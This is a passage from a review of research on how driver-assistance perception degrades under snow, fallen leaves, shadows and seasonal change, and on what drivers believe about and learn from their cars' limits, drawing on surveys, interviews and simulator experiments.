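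The team tested lidar only in clear weather, rain and snow, and only on vehicles. A detector trained in clear weather lost 12.5 points in snow at a minimum overlap of 0.5, and 18.5 points at 0.7. The larger loss at the stricter setting suggests that the detector still finds many vehicles but places them less exactly. A version trained on snow lost less than 4 points in clear weather, and Kent and colleagues suggest that training in hard conditions makes a detector more robust in easier ones. Their camera results don't fit that pattern, because the camera detector trained on snow lost 15.3 points in summer and 19.3 in autumn, the largest loss of all.

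These scores measure how well software finds objects in autumn scenes, not how well it finds lane lines, so they might barely change if leaves covered every line on the route.

### Lane lines under cover

The tests that come closest to a leaf-covered lane line use a substitute for the leaves. Carow and colleagues painted the lines out of their video. Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025), in *SnowyLane*, simulated German rural roads under different amounts of snow. They trained three lane detectors on 10,000 summer images and measured the share of points along each lane line that the detectors placed within 5 pixels of the truth:

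| Lane detector | Summer | Light snow | Full cover | Full cover, after training on snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| RESA | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| UFLD | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

In light snow, the lane lines were still visible, but the white surroundings and wet road reduced the accuracy of two of the detectors by more than a third. A driver who waits for the lines to disappear before taking over may therefore wait too long.

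UFLD seems to cope well with full cover, even though it can't see any paint, because it draws the lane where lanes usually are. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that every road in their data has two lanes of a fixed width, which the detector could learn from the summer images. Whether its output looks mediocre, useless or safe depends on the measure. Its accuracy in three dimensions fell from 0.82 in summer to 0.14 under full cover, but it still scored 0.94 on the team's safety measure, which runs from 0 to 1.

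This kind of guess could easily produce a silent failure, which the driver would notice only when the road narrows or splits.

The figures for full snow cover can't be used to estimate how the detectors would perform on leaves, because snow is smooth and white like the paint, while leaves are brown, patchy and full of edges. Training greatly improved how two of the detectors handled snow. Training on leaves might help too, but a developer would first have to collect or simulate the images.

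Software can also find the lane from roadside posts instead of painted lines. German rural roads have marker posts 0.5 m outside the lane lines, and the lanes in the simulation are 3.5 m wide. If the posts on either side are d metres apart, the number of lanes is (d − 1) / 3.5, so a gap of 8 m means two lanes. On fully snow-covered roads, a lidar detector trained only on summer data detected the posts with a three-dimensional accuracy of 0.74. Two camera detectors with the same training scored zero because they could not distinguish white posts from a white background. After training on snow, the camera detectors did about as well as the lidar.

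A car that steered by posts would have different limits from one that steers by painted lines, because it would be affected less by leaves on the asphalt and more by missing posts. A driver who switched to it after correctly learning that their old car followed painted lines would have the wrong mental model of the new one.

Stored maps change the limits too. With the map method of Carow and colleagues, the projected lines slipped sideways on bends even when satellite positioning was at its most precise, because readings of the car's heading arrived too rarely. The team estimated the heading between readings from the rate of turn and the time since the last reading, but this did not fully solve the problem. A car rounding a bend with a radius of 50 m at 40 km/h turns by about 1.3 degrees in a tenth of a second, and a heading error of that size moves a line 20 m ahead by about 45 cm.

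Carow and colleagues judged the results by eye because no accepted score existed, which makes their method hard to compare with others. Wooded bends cause problems for the map as well as the camera, because the delay on curves combines with a weaker satellite signal under trees.

### Marks that look like lane lines

Leaves hide lane lines, and other things on the road look like them. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added 14 kinds of disturbance to simulated roads, such as cracks, tyre marks, the shadows of fences and wires, and reflections on wet asphalt. The 14 did not include leaves. The team trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 images without disturbances, then tested them on matching scenes with and without the disturbances.

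Accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 percentage points. The drop was 7.2 points for shadows, 7.0 for reflections, 3.0 for traffic in front of the lines and 2.6 for road damage. The amount of disturbance mattered more than the type. The average drop was 2.5 points at the mildest of five levels and 19.1 at the most severe. Knowing that shadows are a problem is therefore of limited use to a driver who doesn't know how strong a shadow has to be to cause one.

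A detector that loses little accuracy under disturbances can still be poor overall. SCNN lost the least, 4.1 points, but was only 65% accurate with disturbances. A detector called GANet lost the most, 7.5 points, but was still 81% accurate, which is better than SCNN on clean roads. An operator who wants to know when to take over needs to know both the accuracy and the loss, because SCNN is poor everywhere and GANet gets noticeably worse in particular places.

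Zhang and colleagues also tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about a driving scene in words. Traffic reduced these models' performance the most and shadows the least, whereas shadows reduced the lane detectors' performance the most. The two kinds of software did different tasks and were scored differently, so the sizes of the losses can't be compared, but the order of the conditions can. If a carmaker replaced one kind with the other in an update, the conditions in which the car performs poorly could change while the car and its controls stayed the same.

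The team then had openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used in real cars, drive in the simulator, and counted a failure whenever the car moved more than 28.5 cm sideways within 2.5 seconds. With road damage, this happened in 92% of frames, and in one case tyre marks led the car into a wall. Yet road damage had lowered the lane detectors' accuracy the least. Openpilot has its own perception software, so the two results are only roughly comparable. Still, such mismatches are to be expected, because accuracy is averaged over many points in many images, while a single false line in the wrong place can make a car leave its lane.

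A physical test on a miniature road points the same way. A small wheeled robot that steered with one of the seven lane detectors completed 32 of 40 runs (80%) without a collision on a clean surface, and 9 of 40 (23%) with added shadows or surface damage. The robot updated its steering only twice a second, and the test was far from the conditions of a car at 80 km/h. Still, the drop is much larger than a loss of a few points in accuracy would suggest.

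### One change, then two

Some driving models skip lane detection and turn a camera image directly into steering and throttle. Mallak and Maalouf tested such models in simulated drives of under seven seconds each, built from real recordings. A change from summer to autumn reduced performance by 9.6% on average. A change from dry weather to rain reduced it by 6.9%, and replacing other cars with animals reduced it by 10.3%. A change to urban roads or to night each reduced it by about 31%.

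A change from autumn to spring cost 84.6%, but I would be wary of this figure.

The only autumn-trained model in the main results learned from a single recorded drive, so the loss may be due more to limited training data than to spring itself. In the Michigan data, the autumn-trained detector lost the least performance in other seasons.

The most robust model did much better than these averages. It used image features from BLIP-2, a general-purpose system trained on a huge collection of images. Its driving component learned only from dry summer days on rural roads, but it succeeded in 97% of drives in autumn and 99% in winter snow. The change of season hardly limited this model, but the change to urban roads did, and it succeeded in only 61% of drives there.

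The robust model was slow, taking about 2.4 seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 33 m. A version using features from a different system, CLIP, did nearly as well overall and was more than thirty times faster, so robustness does not always slow a model this much.

Testing one change at a time can make a model look much safer than it is. A model trained on winter snow succeeded in 98% of drives when one condition differed from its training, but in 49% when two did. Part of this gap may be due to which conditions happened to fall into each group.

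Zhang and colleagues found a milder effect in their small test of paired disturbances. GANet lost 7.5 points with one type of disturbance and 8.9 with two, much less than the two separate losses added together.

Conditions can also combine outside the software. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, assessed whether detectors recognise a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

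s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs 26 m on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 m on wet asphalt (f = 0.25).

Vassilev and colleagues found that detection gets worse with distance and that fog and low sun impair it most. On a slippery road, the car has to recognise the sign from twice as far away to brake in time, and its detector is weaker at that distance. A detector that was good enough in August could therefore be too late on wet leaves in November, even with the same score.

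### A year in a forest

For *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) drove a half-tonne robot along six routes in a Quebec forest for a year, in temperatures from −34 °C to 25 °C. They used the 64 km of recordings to compare nine methods for working out how far and in which direction a vehicle has moved. Cars that rely on stored maps have to do something similar, though it is a different task from finding a lane.

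The team compared summer, autumn and winter by measuring errors in the distance travelled over stretches of 10 m. The best lidar method had a median error below 0.6% in all three seasons. Two of the three camera methods got significantly worse after summer, while the third did about as well in autumn as in summer. The error of a simple method that used only wheel rotation and motion sensors rose from below 0.9% in summer to 1.8% in both autumn and winter.

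The researchers traced the cameras' trouble in winter to snow on the ground. Camera methods follow small distinctive features from one image to the next, and those on the nearby ground are the most useful for judging forward movement. In one method, the lower half of the image contained 56% of the features in summer but 1.8% in winter, because fresh snow is almost blank. A camera facing backwards lost fewer features because the robot's tracks were in view. Fallen leaves have plenty of texture, so the losses in autumn probably have another cause.

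Radar changed little with the season, but it was poor all year. One radar method failed in 17% of runs. The other had an average position error of 13% over longer stretches, compared with 3.6% for the wheels and motion sensors alone. Every camera and radar method did worse on average than that baseline. If a system's performance never changes, its operator has no seasonal limit to learn, but this is of little benefit if the performance is bad.

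Maps from another season caused further problems. The radar method almost always lost its position at the start of the route if either the map or the drive came from winter. One camera method lost track within 100 m, and another could start only on the day the team made the map. One lidar method kept its error below about 2% in nearly all combinations of map and drive, but a second reached 44.5% when it used a summer map in winter. How well lidar copes with a change of season therefore depends on the software and the task, not just the sensor.

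Place most clearly affected a function that corrects the robot's position when the software recognises a location the robot has already visited. In one radar system, the function reduced the error by 3.6 percentage points on a short paved loop among buildings. On the other routes, it increased the error by an average of 44 percentage points. The software reported 9,860 recognitions in 48 runs on those routes, and the vast majority were false because one stretch of the forest looks much like the next. Engineers who tested the function only near buildings would have concluded that it helped.

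Boxan and colleagues call a system *brittle* if it fails under stress without a gradual rise in error first, and they consider brittle systems the riskiest to deploy. A gradual rise in error at least gives an operator some warning.

Published scores were a poor guide to performance in the forest. The best camera method had a published error of 0.29% on a standard benchmark, but its error in the forest was 8.7%. The two error measures differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a thirtyfold gap.

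### Cars on sale

US DOT's road-weather tests used production vehicles, which are closer to what drivers own. The results varied between vehicles and between runs of the same vehicle. Both kinds of variation make it harder for drivers to learn a car's limits by trying it out.

If results differ between runs in the same conditions, a limit is a range of snow or leaf cover over which failure becomes more likely, not a fixed amount beyond which the car fails. For example, a car might keep its lane on 90% of passes over a light cover of leaves and on 50% of passes over a heavy one (the figures are invented). A driver who tries each once has a 45% chance of seeing the car succeed on the light cover and fail on the heavy one. There is an equal chance of seeing it succeed on both, and the driver may well then decide that the car can handle heavy cover. In the remaining 10% of cases, the car fails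 on the light cover.

About 20 passes over each kind of cover would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A test team can make that many passes on a closed track, but a driver can't, because the leaves will have dried, blown away or been flattened by traffic long before the twentieth pass, and each failure happens on a public road.

Because vehicles differ, what a driver learns in one car may be wrong in the next. This matters most for people who rent or share cars or have just bought a new one. A neighbour's report that "these systems handle leaves fine" may be accurate for the neighbour's car but not for others.

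Controlled tests avoid much of this trouble. By changing one condition and repeating the run, researchers can show how much worse a particular program performs, and sometimes why. Using those results to predict how a car on sale will behave is much harder.

Part of the difficulty is that the images are simulated. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on their simulated images and tested it on three collections of real ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 5 to 7 points lower than that of detectors trained on the real images. By comparison, the disturbances in the main experiment lowered F1 by an average of 10.5 points. Detectors trained on real images scored 21 to 48 points lower on the simulated test set than on their own, although some of that loss comes from the disturbances. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between simulation and reality as fairly small,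 but these figures suggest that it is large enough to matter when the effect under study is only a few points.

The other difficulty is that most of these tests use research software. A company that sells cars in northern countries presumably trains its software on autumn roads, and it can combine several sensors and many successive images. Its cars' performance may drop much less in autumn than that of a detector trained only on summer scenes, but the cars may also fail in conditions that no public benchmark includes. The company can check how many leaf-covered roads are in its training data and how much leaf cover its lane detection tolerates, but carmakers generally keep such data private, so drivers have to judge their cars' limits without them.

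## Surveys, interviews and observation: what drivers believe about their cars

Most drivers who use automated steering seem to know that bad weather is a problem for it. They are less clear about their own role. Many think they can stop watching the road, and drivers often misjudge what the car will do after they brake or steer.

### Bad weather and difficult roads

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports on a 2021 phone and online survey of 604 US owners who regularly used one of three partial automation systems, General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist or Tesla's Autopilot. The survey asked whether they ever felt comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road and, if so, in what conditions.

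| | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable not watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| Of those, comfortable on free-flowing motorways | 95% | 79% | 75% |
| Of those, comfortable in bad weather | 5% | 13% | 11% |

By these figures, only about 18 of the 604 users (3%) were comfortable not watching the road in bad weather. Even people who treat their car as self-driving mostly make an exception for bad weather. This doesn't show that they understand how weather affects the car, since they may feel less safe in any car when it rains. It also doesn't show that they switch the system off, because the question was about watching the road.

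Some users had learned from the car itself that bad weather can limit the system. Asked why their system had once shut off and refused to restart, six Autopilot users and one Super Cruise user blamed bad weather. Drivers can learn about a limit from a shutdown like this, but not from a silent failure.

In China, Huang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control*, tested what 287 users of advanced partial automation knew about their systems. The participants rated 49 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). One of the statements was that the system may have difficulty in construction zones. If R is the driver's rating and P the perfect answer, either 1 or 6, the score for a statement is

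100 × (5 − |R − P|) / 5

The average score was 62 for statements about limits, 68 for the functions of adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead) and 56 for those of lane centring. Random answers would average 50, and a driver who leaned only slightly towards the right answer every time would score 60. The average user therefore had a vague idea of the limits. Scores for limits ranged from 15 to 92.

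Huang and colleagues recruited through car-owner forums and social media groups. Participants were 30 years old on average, and 91% were men. Owners who never visit a forum may well know less about their cars.

Drivers seem less aware of limits that depend on the road than of limits that depend on the weather. Huang and colleagues cite a survey by Larsson (2012) in which about 30% of 130 Volvo owners did not know that their adaptive cruise control had difficulty with curves and roundabouts. They also cite DeGuzman and Donmez (2021), who found that 47% of owners had misconceptions about adaptive cruise control, such as believing that it easily handles curvy roads or stationary vehicles.

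One possible explanation is that drivers judge what is hard for the car by what is hard for them. Heavy rain is hard for both, but a stationary car in daylight is easy for a person to see. A leaf-covered road on a clear day also looks easy, so drivers who reason this way would probably not expect it to cause the car trouble.

### Asking about leaves

A survey could ask drivers directly whether leaves are a problem for automated steering, but the question might suggest the answer. A driver who had never thought about leaves could work it out on the spot, or simply agree, and would wrongly count as having already known the limit.

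Researchers can estimate how much of the agreement is guesswork by adding a plausible but false limit. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 80% of drivers agree that leaves cause trouble, and 50% agree with the false limit. If a share k of drivers really know about leaves, and the others agree half the time, then

k + 0.5 × (1 − k) = 0.8

and k is 60%. This assumes that drivers guess equally often about both limits, which depends on how plausible the false one sounds. It also doesn't help with drivers who work out the right answer only when someone asks.

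An open question avoids most of this trouble but can understate what drivers know. A driver asked to list the system's limits may know about leaves but not think to mention them. The list may still be the better measure of what the driver will remember on the road, where nobody prompts them.

### Whose job it is to watch

In the survey by Mueller and colleagues, regular users disagreed far more about supervision than about weather. 60% of Super Cruise users thought texting was safe with the system on, compared with 32% of Autopilot users and 14% of ProPILOT Assist users. No more than 3% of any group thought it was safe with the system off. None of the three systems can replace the driver at any point.

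Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in certain conditions, which may suggest that they can look away too. But its users also differed from the others in ways unrelated to the car. About 61% were 55 or older, compared with 31% of Autopilot users, so the survey can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of who buys the car. It also excluded 256 owners who never or almost never used their system, some of whom may have given up on it because they ran into its limits.

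Among regular users, 48% of the Autopilot group and about a quarter of each of the other groups had needed to intervene suddenly after the car did something unexpected. The last time this happened, 76% of those Autopilot users had at least one hand on the wheel, compared with 53% of the Super Cruise users. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has less time to correct a drift on a bend.

*Can Drivers Construct Accurate Mental Models of Autopilot?* (2025) describes interviews with ten people who had never used adaptive cruise control before commuting in a Tesla Model S for a week. Most had a fairly accurate idea of what Autopilot could do, but the interviews revealed dangerous misunderstandings about where it can't be used, particularly in cities, and about the driver's job as its supervisor. Ten people are too few to estimate how common either misunderstanding is, and a week of commuting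 covers few roads and little variety of weather. But open interviews can reveal mistakes that survey writers would not have thought to ask about.

People may also describe their habits too favourably. Drivers who answered the online questionnaire in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* said they monitored the car's performance most of the time. The paper contrasts their answers with studies and videos of drivers misusing Autopilot, including in bad weather. But drivers sometimes admit to risky habits. In the survey of regular users, 44% of Autopilot users said they texted at least sometimes when the system was on, compared with 18% when it was off.

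### Who controls what after the driver steps in

A driver who sees leaves ahead may brake, steer or press the accelerator, and each action can change what the car does next. In *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 838 licensed drivers, mostly in the US and UK, about who would mainly control speed, distance and steering after each action. They compared the answers for partial automation with the owner's manuals of nine car brands.

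| Driver's action | Said the driver then controls speed | Said the driver then steers | What the nine brands' systems did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 87% | 77% | All switched off speed control; brands differed on steering |
| Turns the wheel | 46% | 94% | All kept speed control on; five switched off steering |
| Presses the accelerator | 86% | 44% | About half kept speed control on |

Nearly half of respondents thought that turning the wheel would return speed control to the driver, which was wrong for all nine brands. A driver who steers around a pile of leaves on a wet road may expect the car to slow down, when it actually holds its set speed despite the reduced grip. The survey also found that 23% expected the car to keep steering after the driver braked. In a car where braking switches off both steering and speed control, a driver who believes this could fail to take over the steering.

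On average, fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people were often wrong without saying they were unsure. But only 229 of the 838 respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance, so the results show what drivers in general expect more than what owners have learned. Some of the disagreement may also come from the word "mainly", since many lane-keeping systems only help a driver who is already steering.

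The survey also asked about conditional automation (SAE Level 3), in which the car drives itself in certain conditions and the driver must take over on request. Respondents expected this kind of car to keep control more often, and 48% thought it would still steer after the driver braked. Roles were much clearer after a takeover request, when fewer than 10% expected the car to keep any of the three tasks. A driver who steps in because of leaves, before the car has detected a problem, gets no such request.

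Owners also misunderstand the steering of their own cars. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan vehicles with partial automation. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems kept lane centring on while the driver steered within the lane, a design called *cooperative steering*, but the Tesla and General Motors systems did not. Most owners in every group, including the Tesla and General Motors owners, thought their own system kept lane centring on.

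The mistake matters most in a car like a Tesla, whose lane centring switches off completely when the driver overrides it. A driver might nudge the wheel to avoid some leaves and then relax, expecting the car to go on steering. The car will maintain its speed but leave its lane unless the driver notices that the steering is off. The General Motors system pauses lane centring while the driver steers and then resumes it, so the same belief does less harm.

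Some drivers don't know whether they use these functions. Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker (2026), in *I don't know if I use it*, reanalysed the survey of 838 drivers and found that between 6% and 7% didn't know whether they used adaptive cruise control. The share was 11% among people who drove less than 5,000 km a year and 12% among those without a car of their own. These figures don't include drivers who were sure but wrong. The paper concludes that the context of driving matters more than the driver's characteristics. But it counts car ownership and yearly distance as context, although they describe the driver at least as much, and the 12% figure represents only 12 people.

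### Learning where to switch it off

Many drivers learn their system's limits by using it. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 people in North America who used Tesla's Autopilot. Most also used its Full Self-Driving Beta, which was also partial automation but worked on ordinary streets as well as motorways. The interviewers asked whether and why drivers switched each system off, and when the systems switched themselves off. These questions didn't mention weather or lane markings, but drivers brought up both, as well as curves, hills and roadworks.

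These answers are better evidence of working knowledge than agreement with a survey statement, because the interviewers didn't suggest them. They don't show how common the knowledge is, since the study reports any reason with at least five mentions, which could mean 5% of the group. Some drivers may also have first learned about a problem from an online forum, where the researchers recruited them, rather than on the road.

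The interviews suggest that much of what drivers learn is about particular places. One driver always switched Autopilot off at a certain motorway corner where the map was wrong, and switched it back on afterwards. Another tested each software update on the same stretches of road and avoided the ones where it failed until the next update. A third kept a close watch on the system in New York City because "I haven't tested it in this environment enough".

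Learning the system's limits one road at a time is sensible for map errors, which stay in one place, but it works badly for fallen leaves. A driver who has used the system safely on a wooded road since June has good reason to trust it there, and the road will still feel familiar in November. Drivers who are careful only on unfamiliar roads would miss the change.

Drivers don't always learn the right lesson from a failure. One driver's car braked suddenly on a clear day, from 80 to about 40 miles per hour, and the driver stopped using the system for roughly a month, even on roads where it worked well. Another driver could not tell what was wrong when the car demanded a takeover. Many drivers took over early, so they never found out whether the car would have handled the situation.

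These drivers were unusual in that nine in ten were men and 30% were engineers. Most were also testing software that needed frequent correction, and one doubted that it could run for ten minutes without a takeover. Drivers get far more practice at recognising failures from a system that fails every few minutes than from one that fails once a year. As systems improve, drivers will probably learn less about the remaining limits from experience.

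Drivers may come to trust a system more without understanding it better. Among the users in China who knew least about their systems, those with over a year's experience scored 0.9 points higher on a five-point trust scale than those with less than a month's. Huang and colleagues found some significant differences in trust between knowledge groups among newer users, but none among those with more than a year's experience. The study compared different people, so it can't show how anyone's trust changed. Only 52 people had more than a year's experience, and the team split them into four knowledge groups, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

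### Expectations formed before the first drive

Drivers don't start learning with an open mind. Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, combined four studies to explain how drivers form a mental model:

1. An online survey in 2018 asked about 2,100 drivers in Germany, Spain, the US and China where and when they used driver assistance.
2. A study in Gothenburg recorded 132 cars for seven months in 2018–2019 and followed this with interviews of 12 drivers.
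3. Twenty novices in the San Francisco area tried a car that seemed to offer both partial automation and driverless operation.
4. Sixteen novices in Gothenburg tried a car that seemed to offer partial and conditional automation.

The last two were *Wizard-of-Oz* studies, in which a hidden person does some or all of the driving that participants attribute to software. The method lets researchers study reactions to systems that don't exist yet, but it may give participants too favourable a view of automation, because a human driver can handle situations that real software might not.

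Novakazi identifies six influences on how drivers perceive a system. Four come from the driver: preconceptions, previous experience, trust and a sense of safety. The other two are the car's behaviour and the information drivers receive about it. Drivers use all six to work out when they can use the system, what it does, and what they should do themselves. Knowing about leaves helps a driver judge when to use the system, but a driver who judges this correctly may still not know that they have to watch the road.

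Drivers' preconceptions can be so strong that they think they know about a system they could not have heard of. One participant in the second Gothenburg study said that they had read about one of the car's modes and thought it worked well in cities, but the researchers had built that mode as a prototype for the study.

Drivers also assumed that the car was aware of its surroundings, and they rated it as more capable when it required less of them. These beliefs could make a silent failure harder to spot. If a driver believes that the car understands the road much as a person does, a smooth drive over fallen leaves looks like evidence that it can detect the lane, even if it is only estimating the lane's position from where it usually is.

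Drivers differ on whether to use assistance when they are tired or distracted. In the first Gothenburg study, one driver turned it on when distracted or not fully alert, for extra safety. But several drivers interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter switched Full Self-Driving Beta off when tired, because they knew it needed close attention. These drivers better understood what supervision requires, perhaps because their software made mistakes so often.

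Novakazi's model is useful for listing what might shape a driver's beliefs, but it comes mainly from interviews and observation. It doesn't measure how much each influence matters or predict which drivers will misjudge a particular limit.

### Recordings of everyday driving

Researchers have to record what drivers do to find out whether they avoid conditions that their cars handle badly. The 132 cars in Gothenburg logged speed, location, wiper use and road conditions, so the team could compare the times when drivers used the systems with the times when they switched them off. Both the recordings and the interviews showed that road, traffic and weather conditions influenced use. In the four-country survey, drivers often reported using systems outside the conditions the systems were designed for.

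In a review of earlier research, however, Mohammad and colleagues conclude that some drivers avoid the systems in poor weather but that the overall effect on use is minimal. They base this on two papers, one reporting the Gothenburg recordings and the other the four-country survey. Their conclusion counts against the idea that drivers who know that weather affects the systems will act on that knowledge.

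Drivers who keep using the system in rain aren't necessarily making a mistake, because a camera can often detect lane lines through light rain. Wiper data show whether it is raining but not whether the lines are visible, so they could completely miss the most relevant conditions, such as a dry road covered in leaves.

*Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, another recording study, filmed 30 people who each drove one of five partially automated cars for six to eight weeks. They were told not to use the automation on one day each week. This makes the comparison between driving with and without it fairer, because drivers who are free to choose may switch the system off mainly on difficult roads, where they would behave differently anyway. On average, the participants used the automation more than 70% of the time, and the rate stayed fairly steady throughout.

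A steady rate could mean that drivers weren't learning to avoid bad conditions, but they could also have changed where they used the system without changing how much they used it overall. A driver who spends 20% of their time on leaf-covered roads could reach 70% overall by using the automation equally everywhere, or by never using it on those roads and using it 87.5% of the time elsewhere. Six to eight weeks is also too short to follow the same driver from summer into autumn.

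Recordings can also be biased, because volunteers who know they are being filmed may drive more carefully. They show what drivers do but not why. A driver who switches the system off before a leafy bend may have recognised that leaves could hide the lane markings, or may just enjoy steering through bends. But a camera facing the road could record how much of the markings was visible each time a driver used the system, without researchers having to mention leaves to the driver.

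## Controlled experiments: what knowing a limit changes

To test whether knowing about a limit helps drivers when they reach it, researchers can tell some people about the limit, leave others uninformed, and put everyone through the same failure. Recordings of everyday driving can't show whether the knowledge itself helps, because drivers who know more may also be more experienced or more cautious.

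### Three descriptions of one cruise control

The psychologists Beggiato and Krems published an experiment on adaptive cruise control in 2013. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes how 51 people, in three matched groups of 17, read different accounts of the same system. One group's account was correct, another's left out the problems they were about to meet, and the third's included extra problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

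Trust rose steadily in the group given the correct account of the cruise control, even though the system sometimes failed. It also rose in the group that had read about extra problems, though from a lower starting point. The group given the idealised account started with slightly more trust, lost it over the three drives and did not regain it.

Participants also did a visual side task throughout each drive. The researchers counted how often they completed it, reasoning that a driver who expects trouble will pay the task less attention. Drivers with the correct account cut back on the task before a problem developed, while those with the idealised account did so only after they had experienced the problem once.

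The side task is a better guide to how someone would behave on a leafy road than a trust rating, because it shows whether a driver's caution changes from one stretch to the next. But it doesn't show whether they would take over in time. The track was also the same on every drive, so some uninformed drivers may have learned where the problems occurred rather than what caused them.

The extra problems faded from drivers' mental models, and by the second drive these drivers were less alert in the situations they had been warned about. That was reasonable, since the warnings were false. But drivers can't tell a true warning about a rare condition from a false one until the condition arises, and Beggiato's second study suggests that true warnings fade too. Fifteen drivers new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual, then drove the same real route ten times in two months. Limits they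 didn't meet on the route tended to disappear from their mental models. A driver who reads about leaves in March and sees none until November could easily forget the warning.

In the road study, trust and learning followed the *power law of learning*, under which each attempt adds less than the one before. If a task takes T minutes the first time, it takes T × n⁻ᵇ minutes the nth time, where b sets the speed of learning. If b were 0.3, to take an invented value, the second attempt would be 19% quicker than the first, but the tenth only 3% quicker than the ninth. Drivers' trust and learning levelled off after five drives, or 185 km. Many owners drive that far in their first week or two, so their understanding of the system may stop changing long before they encounter its seasonal limits.

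### What an error does to trust

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma viewed slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students at first assumed that the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

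A calculation with invented figures shows how an explanation can have both effects. Suppose a driver thinks there is a 10% chance that a car's automated steering is poor, meaning that it errs on 20% of stretches of any kind, and assumes that good steering errs on 1%. The car then errs on a stretch covered in leaves. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the steering is poor rises from 10% to 69%.

Now suppose the driver knew beforehand that good and poor steering both err on 20% of leaf-covered stretches. An error there would not help the driver tell which kind the car has, so the chance would stay at 10%.

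An error the driver was not warned about can therefore reduce trust on every road, including clear roads, where the car may be excellent. An error the driver was warned about does not change trust on clear roads, which is appropriate only if the car steers well there. The driver has to watch the car on clear roads to find out whether it does.

In Beggiato and Krems's experiment, the drivers whose trust fell had at first been given too favourable an account of the system, so part of the fall may have been a correction. Forewarning kept trust up in all the experiments, but that doesn't mean the trust was well calibrated.

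### Strong and weak mental models

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity partly funded by American motoring clubs, studied what drivers do when adaptive cruise control fails to respond. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020) describes the experiment, in which 78 drivers used a simulator at the University of Iowa. All of them learned how to switch the system on and adjust it, but only the 39 in the "strong" group received detailed information about its functions and limits. On a test before the drive, the strong group answered 93% of questions correctly, and the other drivers, the "weak" group, answered 66% correctly.

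| Event | Did the cruise control respond? | Who was more likely to switch it off? | Who switched it off sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work zone | No | No difference | Strong group |
| Vehicle ahead, off-centre in its lane | No | No difference | Strong group |
| Slow motorcycle | No | Strong group | Strong group |
| Slow vehicle ahead | Yes | Strong group | No difference |

Drivers in the weak group also came much closer to the obstacles. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, each second of delay brings a car 11 m nearer to a motorcycle. Collisions were rare, but the weak group had more of them.

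In the event with the slow vehicle, the strong group switched the cruise control off more often even though it was already braking. Those drivers may have become more cautious in general, as well as better at predicting where the system fails. Extra caution near a slow vehicle does little harm, but a driver who switches the system off whenever anything looks unusual isn't using precise knowledge of its limits.

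The comparison also wasn't fully random, because the researchers assigned people to groups partly by using a screening questionnaire about their experience with adaptive cruise control. Some of the strong group's advantage may therefore have come from practice rather than the information. Still, a modest amount of information was associated with a large difference in knowledge, and higher test scores with faster reactions.

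In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences* (2022), the foundation followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. They took the same kind of test six times over six months, then drove in the simulator. Their knowledge improved, mostly because they learned more about the system's limits, but only among drivers who already knew a fair amount. Some of those who knew little got worse, and one subgroup had poor knowledge but high confidence.

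Ordinary owners may well learn less than the participants did. They took repeated tests and reported every week on anything the system did that confused them, which would have encouraged them to think about its limits.

The gains over six months can occur alongside the fading memory of limits that Beggiato found, although the two seem to conflict. A driver who encounters five limits and forgets two rare ones scores higher on a test of all of them, yet knows less about the rare ones. Leaves would be among these rare limits for anyone who bought a car in spring.

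Test scores didn't predict how the new owners responded in the simulator, perhaps because the pandemic had reduced the sample. As a group, they fell between the strong and weak groups of the earlier study in both knowledge and driving performance. The foundation counts this as further support for a link between knowledge and performance, but the three groups had different histories, and the more direct test, within the group of new owners, found no link.

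### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

Knowing about a limit isn't always enough to make drivers act on it. In the test-track experiments that Victor, Tivesten and colleagues describe in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), more than a quarter of the drivers who had learned that their car doesn't detect objects on the road didn't steer around one.

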